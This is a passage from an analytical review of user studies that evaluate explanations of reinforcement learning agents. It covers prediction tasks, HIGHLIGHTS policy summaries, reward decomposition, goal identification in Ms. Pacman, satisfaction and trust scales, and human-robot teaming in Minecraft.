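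Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task, where participants answered "What would you do next?" by choosing their own action to support the agent's work, not by predicting the agent's action. To do well, they needed to know the order of steps in the project, which a distal explanation helps to teach. The improvement from 50% to 81% is good evidence that the explanations helped people cooperate with the agent, but not that people could predict what it would do next.

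The fighting scenario nearly repeated the first experiment, and causal explanations again improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points. This result supports the first experiment but is not conclusive, because the strength of the evidence depends on the statistical test. A comparison of the raw proportions gave p = 0.019, but it treated each person's four answers as independent. A t-test on the prediction scores gave p = 0.056.

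Another way to explain an agent is to tell people what it is trying to avoid. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes training additional models alongside the agent to estimate how strongly each source of reward or penalty influences each part of the environment. A resulting explanation might be that going down would take the agent through a region influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, and that going up feels safer.

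The 81 participants watched an agent cross a room to a green square and predicted whether it would go up or down. In the first of three rounds, the researchers chose the dangerous object after each person had answered, so that every prediction was wrong and everyone had something to learn. The same object stayed dangerous in the next two rounds, and the researchers scored only those.

| Explanation | People | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
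|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heat map of values | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average values of two paths | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Experiential explanations significantly outperformed no explanation, but not the two rival explanations. The groups were small, so the difference between 86% and 67% for both rounds is four people.

The task also suited this kind of explanation. Once an explanation had identified blue obstacles as dangerous, participants could answer the next two questions by looking for the route that avoided blue. They had learned something true about the agent's rewards, but they did not need to know how much danger the agent would accept for a shorter route. Most people without explanations also answered correctly in each round. Their written reasons most often referred to what the agent had done before, while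 people with experiential explanations mostly referred to the objects and to safety. The accuracy score does not distinguish between these kinds of reasoning.

### Reading an action from a decision tree

Some explanations are complete enough that a reader can work out the agent's next action mechanically. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents to play games and then fitted simpler models to the agents' recorded actions. One model was a decision tree for Ms. Pacman, and a study tested how well 50 people could use it.

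A neural network first turns the game screen into 16 numbers, and the tree compares some of these numbers, rather than ghosts or pellets, with fixed thresholds. In the paper's worked example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above the threshold of 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0, below 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left again and arrives at action 7. The study had four questions of this kind, each with its own list of feature values. One list included 6909.615 for feature 2, 2007.798 for feature 4 and 15111.683 for feature 12.

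Qian and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action. Someone who had never seen Ms. Pacman could get full marks by comparing numbers correctly, without knowing what feature 13 represents, why a high value leads to action 7 or what the agent is trying to do. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The study also had no comparison group. Participants could see the tree while answering, so their answers did not test what they remembered about the agent.

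The tree is also only an approximation of the original agent, and the printed version is cut to three levels to make it readable. Reading it correctly would be more valuable if the same small tree controlled the game, because people would then be following the actual decision rule. Even then, a pilot who could predict the aircraft only by looking up thresholds would need the feature values and enough time to check them before each decision.

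### What a correct prediction shows

Anderson and colleagues describe prediction as a high standard, since a good mental model lets people understand a system's behaviour and a very good one lets them predict it. This view is reasonable because participants must commit to a prediction before they see the answer, and they get no credit for sounding confident or being vague. If they keep predicting correctly in varied and unfamiliar situations, their success is hard to explain unless they know something about the agent.

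People may predict an agent's next action correctly only because they have noticed a habit. One of the Ms. Pacman agents in *ReShap* chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. After watching for a few minutes, anyone could predict its next action perfectly without knowing why it chose that action or whether it would ever choose another.

People in a comparison group can notice the same habits, but a higher score in the explained group does not show how the explanation helped. It may have taught people about the agent's policy, about good play or about which colour to avoid. Madumal and colleagues assume in their main hypothesis that only the explanations affect participants' mental models. Even if that is true, their explanations were largely lessons about the game.

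Researchers can separate these possibilities by choosing decisions where they lead to different answers. For example, with a discount factor of 0.6, the agent in the five-cell grid gives much less weight to later rewards. If it starts in the empty cell or in the mud, it goes east to the large chest. A participant who has watched only those episodes would expect it to go east from cell 2 as well. So would someone who adds up the points, since the eastern route earns 8 in total and the small chest earns 4. But the agent goes west from cell 2, because the delayed reward is worth only 2.4 to it. A participant who predicts west, and explains that the agent is impatient, has learned something about this agent.

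Wrong predictions can be misleading too. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 again and the small chest holds 6.2 points. Going east is worth 6.3, so the agent goes east, but it would go west if the small chest held 6.4. A participant may know that the agent assigns a positive value to the large chest, a negative value to mud and more value to earlier rewards, and still be unable to tell which option is worth slightly more. An ordinary accuracy score counts this mistake the same as one by someone who has not noticed the large chest at all. Near-ties like this may account for some of the uneven results in the four-tower study, where several maps contained the same types of objects with different amounts of health.

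One remedy is to weight each mistake by the difference between the agent's values for the chosen action and the predicted one. In this example the mistake would have a weight of 0.1, compared with 2.3 when the small chest holds 4. This weighting gives a fairer measure of how well someone understands the agent's preferences, but a poor measure of safety, because an agent with faulty values may assign almost equal values to two actions when one of them would be disastrous.

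Accuracy on single actions is also a poor guide to how a whole episode will turn out. In a simulated Moon landing, Qian and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same agent. One matched the agent's action in 78% of states but achieved only 46% of the agent's total reward when it controlled the lander. The other matched 73% and achieved almost twice the agent's reward. A person who correctly predicts about four actions in five could be just as wrong about where the lander will end up, because a few mistaken actions can change every state that follows.

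## Recognising the agent's goal and overall strategy

Researchers test whether people understand an agent's long-run behaviour, as well as whether they can predict its single moves. Participants may have to pick the agent's goal from a list, rank its priorities, or choose the better of two agents. A test pilot deciding how much of a flight to hand over to an agent needs this kind of knowledge more than a forecast of the next control input.

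The tasks differ in how much understanding they require. Someone can choose the better of two agents by noticing that one keeps dying, without knowing what either is trying to do. To rank an agent's priorities, a person has to separate behaviours that often occur together. For example, a car that heads for the right-hand lane also changes lanes to get there. To name an agent's goal, a person has to connect what it does at one moment with the reward it collects over a whole game.

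### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses what to show

People can learn a strategy by watching the agent, but most of what an agent does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a way to pick out the moments worth watching, and several later studies build on it. The method treats a state as important if the choice of action there could make a large difference to the agent's expected return:

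$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The algorithm runs the trained agent through a set of simulated games (50 in the original study) and calculates $I(s)$ during play. It keeps a list of the five most important states found so far, replacing the least important when it finds a more important one. Each state becomes a clip of 40 steps, with 29 before the state and 10 after it. After adding a state, the algorithm ignores the next 50 steps so that clips do not overlap.

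Suppose a driving agent has three possible actions in each of two states, with these values:

| State | Best action | Second-best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Overtake: 10 | Stay in lane: 9.9 | Hit the barrier: −20 | 30 | 0.1 |
| Motorway exit | Take the exit: 10 | Drive past: 4 | Stop: 3 | 7 | 6 |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose the open road because it ranks states by the gap between the best and worst action values. But nearly all of that gap comes from an action no competent driver would consider, and the real decision, whether to overtake, hardly matters. Missing the exit lowers the value by 6, so subtracting the second-best value instead of the worst ranks the exit above the open road. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* made this change for Ms. Pacman. That version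 of the game has nine actions, including redundant diagonal moves that the agents always gave low values, so the gap to the worst action was not informative.

Both versions of the rule miss dangers that the agent has not learned to recognise. For example, a child might step into the road when the agent can only brake or drive on. If the agent has never learned to recognise pedestrians, it might value driving on at 10 and braking at 9.9. The state's importance would be 0.1, so the summary would leave out the clip an assessor most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states people would consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents.

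The rule does not account for how often a situation arises, so a viewer can give too much weight to a rare event. It can also fill a summary with similar states. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. The new state replaces that one only if it is more important, which leaves room for states that are less important but different.

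### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched a summary of each agent in a pair, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they chose the agent with the higher average score.

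In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly sampled clips, although the difference was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play, which resemble what people see if they watch until they run out of time. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early on. One participant expected the strongest agent's risky turns to end its game sooner than the weakest agent's.

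In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had a clearer advantage over random clips, with odds ratios of 3.1 and 5.2. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly outperformed HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents. People chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers feel they have seen enough because they don't know what a short summary leaves out.

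Participants' reasons show that a correct choice can require little understanding of the agent's strategy. Some participants described a skill, such as luring ghosts and then eating them. Others chose the agent that had cleared more of the maze, but the amount cleared may depend on how late in the game a clip begins.

People can prefer written summaries without being better at identifying an agent from them. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to summarise an agent's strategy from text descriptions of 50 recorded episodes. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants then had to match summaries to the right agent among three videos. They did better than chance with both formats, with no significant difference between the formats on any of the three questions. One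 participant praised the text for explaining why the agent made odd turns. But the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were inferred from behaviour.

Summarising two agents separately can hide how they differ, because both may act the same way in their most important states. Amitai and Amir (2022) demonstrated this limitation in *I Don't Think So*. Their alternative method finds states where the two agents would act differently and shows how the resulting paths diverge.

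Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, applied the same idea to an agent that changes in response to feedback. The 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid world of coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed whichever ready-made policy agreed best with the corrections so far. A control group received the new policy automatically. Everyone else watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change. One group saw the policies on the grid where it had just corrected the agent, another on a random grid, and another on the grid where the policies' scores differed most.

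Some updates made the agent worse on average across 18 test grids. People who saw the high-contrast grid correctly rejected these updates 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar grid. The researchers had warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, at 4.90 and 4.98 out of 7.

However, the system found the high-contrast grid by scoring both policies with the same reward function that defined the right answer. A system with access to that function could tell the user directly which policy is better. The p-values may also overstate the evidence. In the overall comparison of these two groups, the test statistic is larger than it could be if each person contributed one score, so the analysis must have treated each person's repeated choices as independent.

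### Ranking what the agent values

Reward bars seem well suited to showing an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* tested them with 127 people on a simulated highway task and 159 on Ms. Pacman. One highway agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Two groups of participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and two saw randomly sampled states, with one group in each pair also seeing reward bars. Participants then compared the rewards two at a time, judging which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

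The bars improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pacman, and adding it to the bars produced no significant overall gain in either environment. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the highway agent above, people who saw both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random states, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. One Pacman agent only slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, and even the most successful groups recognised this about 31% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers.

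The advantage of the bars in Ms. Pacman comes partly from how the test was designed. The maze contains so many normal pills that an agent can focus on them even though each is worth little, so the researchers could not read the agents' priorities directly from the rewards. They decided on the correct answers by watching full games and inspecting the agents' action values. The bars display those same values, split by reward type, so participants could do well by reading the chart. The researchers also replaced the video clips with still images for everyone who saw bars, so nobody saw both bars and motion.

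Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, kept the video and found that a combination did help. Their method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action, follows the consequences for seven steps, and shows them alongside the agent's actual path.

The HIGHLIGHTS rule turned out to be a bad way to choose states for these videos. In the states it picked, the agent returned to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost identical. The five-cell grid has the same problem. The gap in action values is larger in the mud than at the start, but a forced step west from the mud only delays the large chest and adds a second mud penalty. At the start, a step west ends the episode. Amitai and colleagues instead ranked states by how far apart the two paths end up:

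$$\left|V(s_{\text{chosen}}) - V(s_{\text{forced}})\right|$$

Here $V$ is the agent's expected return from a state, and the two states are the ones it reaches after seven steps on each path.

The first study had 115 participants and used three highway agents with the same reward settings as in the earlier experiment. People who saw both counterfactual videos and reward bars ranked 64% of the pairs correctly, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for counterfactual videos alone and 31% for an ordinary summary. In a second study, 49 people scored 63% with the combination, 48% with bars alone and 40% with counterfactual videos alone. They always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised that score, but the first study does not have this problem.

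It is less clear whether the single explanations helped. Their scores of 42% and 45% would be worse than guessing if participants chose between two answers. Amitai and colleagues call these scores better than random, which would make sense if participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, as in the earlier study. The combination's advantage also depended on which states participants saw. In a replication with randomly sampled states, all three explanations worked about equally well when the states were informative.

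People did not favour the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the counterfactual videos first, and 53% ranked the combination last, which one participant called too confusing. In the first study, the least accurate group, which saw only ordinary summaries, gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences between groups were not significant.

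### Naming the goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues asked people to identify what an agent was pursuing overall. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for each step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each step alive, so that the agent learns to die quickly.

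The researchers compared four explanations. A *training video* showed what the agent had done from a similar position during training. A *reward forecast* used text and a chart to show the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. An *action description* stated the agent's next move in words. The fourth was a *saliency map* for that move.

The researchers generated explanations for all four agents on each of 20 game screens, so participants could not tell the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. They recruited 100 people online, and each answered four questions per explanation, choosing a goal and a level of confidence. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how easy each explanation made the task and how well it helped them understand the goal. The table combines the two lowest confidence levels and the two highest, with the number of answers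 in brackets.

| Explanation | Overall accuracy | When unconfident | When neutral | When confident | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) | 2.72 | 3.23 |

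Towers and colleagues credit only the training video with helping people beat chance across the goals. People shown the reward forecast were right in 34.9% of 400 answers, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but much of that margin came from the "lose a life" agent, which they identified 50.5% of the time. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%, which is not significantly different from 25% with roughly 300 answers.

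A minus sign revealed the "lose a life" goal. To tell the other three apart, people had to interpret the size and timing of positive rewards. The forecast should show a steady 0.5 per step for the survival agent and occasional larger rewards for the ghost-hunting agent, but most participants evidently could not use this information. Eighty-seven people got at least one forecast question right, but only nine got three or four right, compared with about five expected from guessing. With the training video, 44 people got three or four right.

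Participants also did well with the action description on one goal, survival, which they identified 46.5% of the time. This is probably because they tended to choose "survive" whichever agent was playing. They gave that answer for 36% of all action descriptions, so they would often have been right about the survival agent without learning anything from the explanation. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die.

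Even with the training video, participants' accuracy ranged from 69.3% for energy pills and ghosts to 40.5% for dots, and slightly more people mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one than identified it correctly. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, probably because participants associated different parts of the screen with each goal than the network did.

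Participants were confident in 54% of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those confident answers were correct. With the training video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 38% to 57%. With the reward forecast, confidence made almost no difference to accuracy. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose for the action description, but this trend depends heavily on nine "very unconfident" answers and 48 "very confident" ones. With the saliency map, 143 of the 188 confident answers were wrong. An assessor who used confidence to decide when to act on these explanations would often act on a wrong answer.

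The ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy either. The training video came first on every measure, but the results for the other three explanations show why researchers cannot substitute ratings for a scored task. People rated their understanding almost as highly with the action description as with the training video, although their accuracy was 24 points lower. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but their accuracy with it was second-highest. A person's total time correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.325).

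The training video may have done best because it was the only explanation that showed the agent playing. No group watched ordinary footage of the same length, so the study cannot separate the effect of choosing a similar position from that of seeing any play. A comparison with random clips, like the one Amir and Amir made, would help to separate them.

Each question also covered a single moment, which may not contain enough evidence to identify a goal. Gyevnar and Towers recommend reward functions that do not overlap, but agents with different rewards can still behave alike. An agent rewarded for eating dots and one rewarded for surviving will both run from a nearby ghost. An assessor could watch for longer to see whether the agent goes back for the dots. Towers and colleagues say they would ask more questions per explanation if they repeated the survey. This would make the scores more precise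 but would not test whether people can combine evidence from several moments of one agent's play.

The study used one game and one agent for each goal, so a participant's success could depend on the quirks of a particular agent. The list of four goals also made the task easier than real debugging, because participants knew that one of the descriptions was correct. A developer whose agent has learned to exploit an unintended source of reward has no such list, and may not have thought of the goal that explains its behaviour.

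## Satisfaction, trust and performance alongside the agent

A person can like an explanation, trust the agent it describes and still rely on that agent at the wrong moments. Researchers measure liking and trust with questionnaires, but to study reliance they have to watch people supervise an agent or work with it.

### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers often borrow their questions from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), who proposed an Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After using the system and seeing its explanations, people rate how much they agree that the explanation is satisfying, seems complete, has enough detail, tells them how to use the system and is useful for their goals, among other statements. They also rate how much they agree that they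 understand how the system works, but no item tests whether they do.

To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers, including one test pilot, whether each draft item was essential, useful or unnecessary. They converted the answers into a ratio from −1 to 1, calculated as $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of judges who endorsed an item. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, equivalent to endorsement by 80% and about 72%. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the usual minimum, but accepted 0.43 because their sample was fairly large. They also counted "useful" as an endorsement, which made the test easier to pass. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different items agree, was high at 0.86. This shows that the items measure something in common, but doesn't identify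 what they measure.

They also tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not a statistically significant one in such a small group (p < 0.08). The paper reports an F statistic of 0.455, which would give a p-value of about 0.5. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since 4.55 would fit the reported p-value. Readers could see the flaws in the bad explanations, so a false explanation that reads well would be a harder test of the scale.

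The trust scale in Hoffman and colleagues' later article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has eight statements. People rate, among other things, whether they are confident in the system, find it predictable, feel safe relying on it and are wary of it. One statement includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Nobody who understands a fallible agent should agree with that, so an explanation that exposes the agent's faults should lower the trust score.

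Researchers often add a workload questionnaire, usually the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental and physical demands, its time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. A high workload can indicate that an explanation takes more attention than it is worth. This may have happened to the people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars in the four-tower game.

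Participants do not always separate the qualities researchers want to measure. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people used several scales, including one for satisfaction, to rate explanations for identifying fake reviews. Each scale was internally consistent, but scores on different scales were so closely related that many of the scales failed standard statistical checks for whether they measured different things. The researchers kept the scales separate because earlier work treats the qualities as distinct. A study that reports gains on several scales may therefore have measured one general impression several times.

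Satisfaction ratings also become impractical as the number of explanations grows. For an agent with 40 decision points per game, users would have to rate an explanation for each one. *Position* (2020) argues that these ratings can assess one or a few explanations, but that larger evaluations need better ways to judge the explanations themselves. Hoffman and colleagues offer a checklist for this purpose, which independent researchers use to mark whether an explanation is, for instance, detailed enough.

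### Trust and appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means relying on the agent when it is right and not relying on it when it is wrong. Suppose an autopilot makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are good. A pilot who accepts all of them makes the right call 80 times. A second pilot accepts 77 decisions, 72 good and 5 bad, and overrides the rest. This pilot also correctly overrides 15 bad decisions, and so makes the right call 87 times. If an explanation persuaded the second pilot to accept everything, agreement with the autopilot would rise, but the pilot would make seven fewer right calls.

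This count is harder to make in a real flight because an override changes the situations that follow, and nobody sees how the autopilot's own choice would have turned out. Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulator by replaying the same moment with and without the override.

*Measures for explainable AI* points out that people hold a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and may trust a system for one task but not for another. A single trust score conceals these differences. The paper recommends asking about trust repeatedly during a study, because a single rating at the end cannot show how trust responds to the agent's mistakes. Even repeated ratings need to be compared with how well the agent performed. In the StarCraft II study, for example, trust did not rise significantly, perhaps because participants correctly judged the agent to be a mediocre player.

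The 2018 draft of the satisfaction scale had an item on whether the explanation lets people judge when to trust the system and when not to. This item came closest to measuring appropriate reliance, but the 2023 version omits it. Even with it, the scale would record only whether people believed they could make that judgement.

### Invented and empty explanations

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether people prefer true explanations. The researchers explained the actions of a medic and an engineer in a simulated rescue mission across 20 rooms. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic rescues the victims. Some agents explored every room first, while others dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them.

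Zhang and colleagues explained an agent's action by fitting a decision tree to the agent's behaviour, extracting the branch that led to the action, and having a language model turn that branch into a short explanation. For comparison, they also gave the language model a sample of the agent's states and actions instead of the branch. Half of the explanations produced this way contained an invented fact or piece of reasoning.

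Forty participants gave 1,106 answers. For each, they saw the agent's situation, its action, what happened afterwards and two explanations, then said which explanation was more helpful or whether they were equally helpful. They significantly preferred the branch explanations to the rival ones. They did not prefer explanations written by a human expert who knew the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in people's preferences between rival explanations that contained inventions and those that did not. Either the inventions did not make an explanation seem less helpful, or people did not notice them. Participants could have caught at least some of these errors, because they could see the current and future states.

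This result is weaker evidence than it first appears because the researchers did not compare the same explanation with and without an invented fact. The explanations in the two subsets could differ in other ways, and participants always compared them with a branch explanation. If the rival explanations were already losing for other reasons, an invented fact could lose them few further votes. The rival explanations did have other defects. When an exploring agent took an action consistent with either strategy, the rival method identified the strategy in none of 20 explanations, compared with 18 of 20 for the branch method. An explanation without invented facts can therefore still be wrong about what the agent is doing.

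The study could also have missed a sizeable difference. Participants compared the branch explanations with three alternatives. If each comparison received a third of the answers and inventions affected half of the alternative explanations, there were about 185 answers per comparison with inventions and 185 without. Even if all of these answers were independent, the difference would have had to be at least about 15 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

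Participants' preferences did not clearly reveal that half of the rival explanations contained inventions, so researchers still need to check explanations against the agent. An explanation that contains an invention can still be useful, however. Zhang and colleagues had the language model predict the agent's next action from the model's own explanations, and found no significant correlation between prediction accuracy and the rate of inventions. They did not test whether people could predict the agent's actions from the same explanations.

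*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) makes the controlled comparison that this study lacks, though on a different kind of task. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should claim their state pensions to receive the most money. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also received a useful explanation of that answer, another received a "placebic" explanation with no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then completed ten new cases without help.

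People who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who received empty ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. Useful explanations also led to significantly larger bonus payments for accuracy than no explanation (p = 0.036), but not to significantly smaller errors (p = 0.073). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so larger errors all earned nothing.

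The explanations in this experiment taught people about a pension calculation rather than an agent's policy, but Shymanski and colleagues had earlier found the same advantage for useful explanations over empty ones in chess puzzles. Recent studies of sequential agents also found mismatches between participants' ratings and their performance. Solomon and colleagues' participants were about equally satisfied whether or not their explanation helped them reject harmful updates, and in Ms. Pacman, participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy for most explanations.

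### The case for keeping ratings

Even an accurate explanation cannot help people who refuse to use it. *Measures for explainable AI* reports that developers of early medical diagnosis systems added explanations after realising that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. It suggests that the most direct test of a system with explanations may be how easily prospective users can be persuaded to adopt it. A low satisfaction score can be an early sign that they will refuse. But the article notes that many users may adopt a system because of shallow explanations, so adoption does not show that the explanations improve anyone's judgement.

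Some explanations are also meant to improve a person's experience. A passenger in a driverless car may want to know why it has stopped, without needing to predict or override it. For that purpose, the passenger's own report is the right measure. The *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) covers a whole encounter with a system's explanations, including whether people found it engaging and learned from it. In a validation test, scores averaged 71 for one group of experiences and 58 for a contrasting group, a large and significant difference. A statistical model correctly identified the group from the responses only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scale may be better at comparing systems than at diagnosing what one user experienced.

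Ratings sometimes agree with performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several explanation methods in a study of human-agent interaction. Its rating scale combined questions about transparency, usability and *simulatability*, which is how easily a person can work through the system's decision. Scores on the scale correlated with trust and with performance. But the researchers derived the scale's three parts from the study's own data, so the relationship needs to be confirmed with new participants.

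*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* also provides some support for using ratings to choose between explanations. People rated its causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, and they also made better predictions with the causal explanations. A developer could therefore have used satisfaction ratings to choose the better explanations, but people's ratings of their own understanding would have been less helpful.

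Gyevnar and Towers argue for scored tasks but would also collect ratings, to check whether people's beliefs about an explanation match how well it works. People who confidently misunderstand an agent may not ask for help or watch it more closely, as they might if they knew they misunderstood it. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it, so ratings collected before a test may be inflated.

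### Working alongside an explained agent

If an explanation is meant to help a person and an agent work together, researchers can measure how well the two do the work. Gyevnar and Towers distinguish between people who oversee an agent, those it assists, and those who act alongside it in the same environment. The test pilot is an overseer, but team experiments more often study people who act alongside the agent and have to divide their attention between the explanation and their own part of the task.

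Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured this downside in the building game Minecraft. A person and a robot had to build a four-level house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The robot could gather materials and craft some items, but only the person could build. They exchanged materials through a chest and could not chat. The person could always see the robot's view of the world.

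The robot used one small decision tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own action based on that inference. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a short status phrase giving the outcome of the robot's decision, and the full decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them to ask about the current situation, how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, but all three ran the same program. Participants' solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers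 classified 17 people as experts and 13 as novices.

| Outcome, compared with no explanation | Status phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the robot's decisions | Better | Better |
| Predicting the robot | No significant gain | Better |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant gain |
| Experts' building time | Slower (both displays combined) | Slower (both displays combined) |
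| Ratings of the robot | Closer to the person | Closer, more intelligent and a better teammate |

The decision tree gave observers the best understanding but did not make either group of builders faster. Novices were significantly slower with it than with the status phrase. Experts who saw only the tree for the robot's actions finished sooner than those who also saw what the robot inferred about them. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading the display took more time than it saved.

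This account is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention directly. Participants completed the NASA workload questionnaire, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Either the displays slowed experts down without making the task feel like more work, or the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect a difference in a group of this size.

Participants' ratings favoured the tree, although it did not speed them up. They considered the robot more intelligent with the tree than with no explanation, even though its program was the same. Trust was also higher than with no explanation among participants who saw only the tree for the robot's actions. A team that chose its display from these ratings would have picked the tree, and its novices would have worked more slowly than with a status phrase.

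The results by expertise need replication. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants after looking at their building times, and the groups were small. The reported test for experts has 33 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated 34 comparisons, two from each expert, as independent. But each expert's two comparisons would share the same no-explanation run, so an unusually fast run would make both explanations seem to slow that expert down. The evidence that explanations slowed experts down is therefore weaker than its p-value suggests.

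The researchers also designed the robot's decision trees by hand, after a pilot study with another 30 people meant to make the robot more cooperative. Each tree described the robot's policy exactly and had only four outcomes. A learned agent's policy may be much larger, and any tree small enough to read during a task may only approximate it. The building task in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* involved a learned agent, and explanations greatly improved people's choice of supporting actions. But those participants answered questions about short scenarios and did not have to read an explanation while doing their own work. The 2026 collaboration study with a hierarchical reinforcement learning agent was too small to settle the question.

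People can work well with a system without having a good mental model of it. *Measures for explainable AI* cites research by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. In the Minecraft study, people could do well by accepting whatever the robot put in the chest. The researchers had tuned the robot to be helpful, so they had little reason to test whether people would recognise bad decisions. To measure appropriate reliance, a team experiment needs an agent that makes some wrong decisions, and a record of whether the person overrides those and accepts the rest.

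## The after-action review in military and other training

An after-action review is a structured debrief in which people who have just finished a task work out what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to change. The U.S. Army developed it in the mid-1970s for soldiers training in mock battles. Researchers later adapted it to give people a fixed procedure for judging AI agents. Without one, people assessing the same agent may reach different conclusions only because their methods differ, as Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) point out in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*.

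### From the umpire's verdict to a discussion

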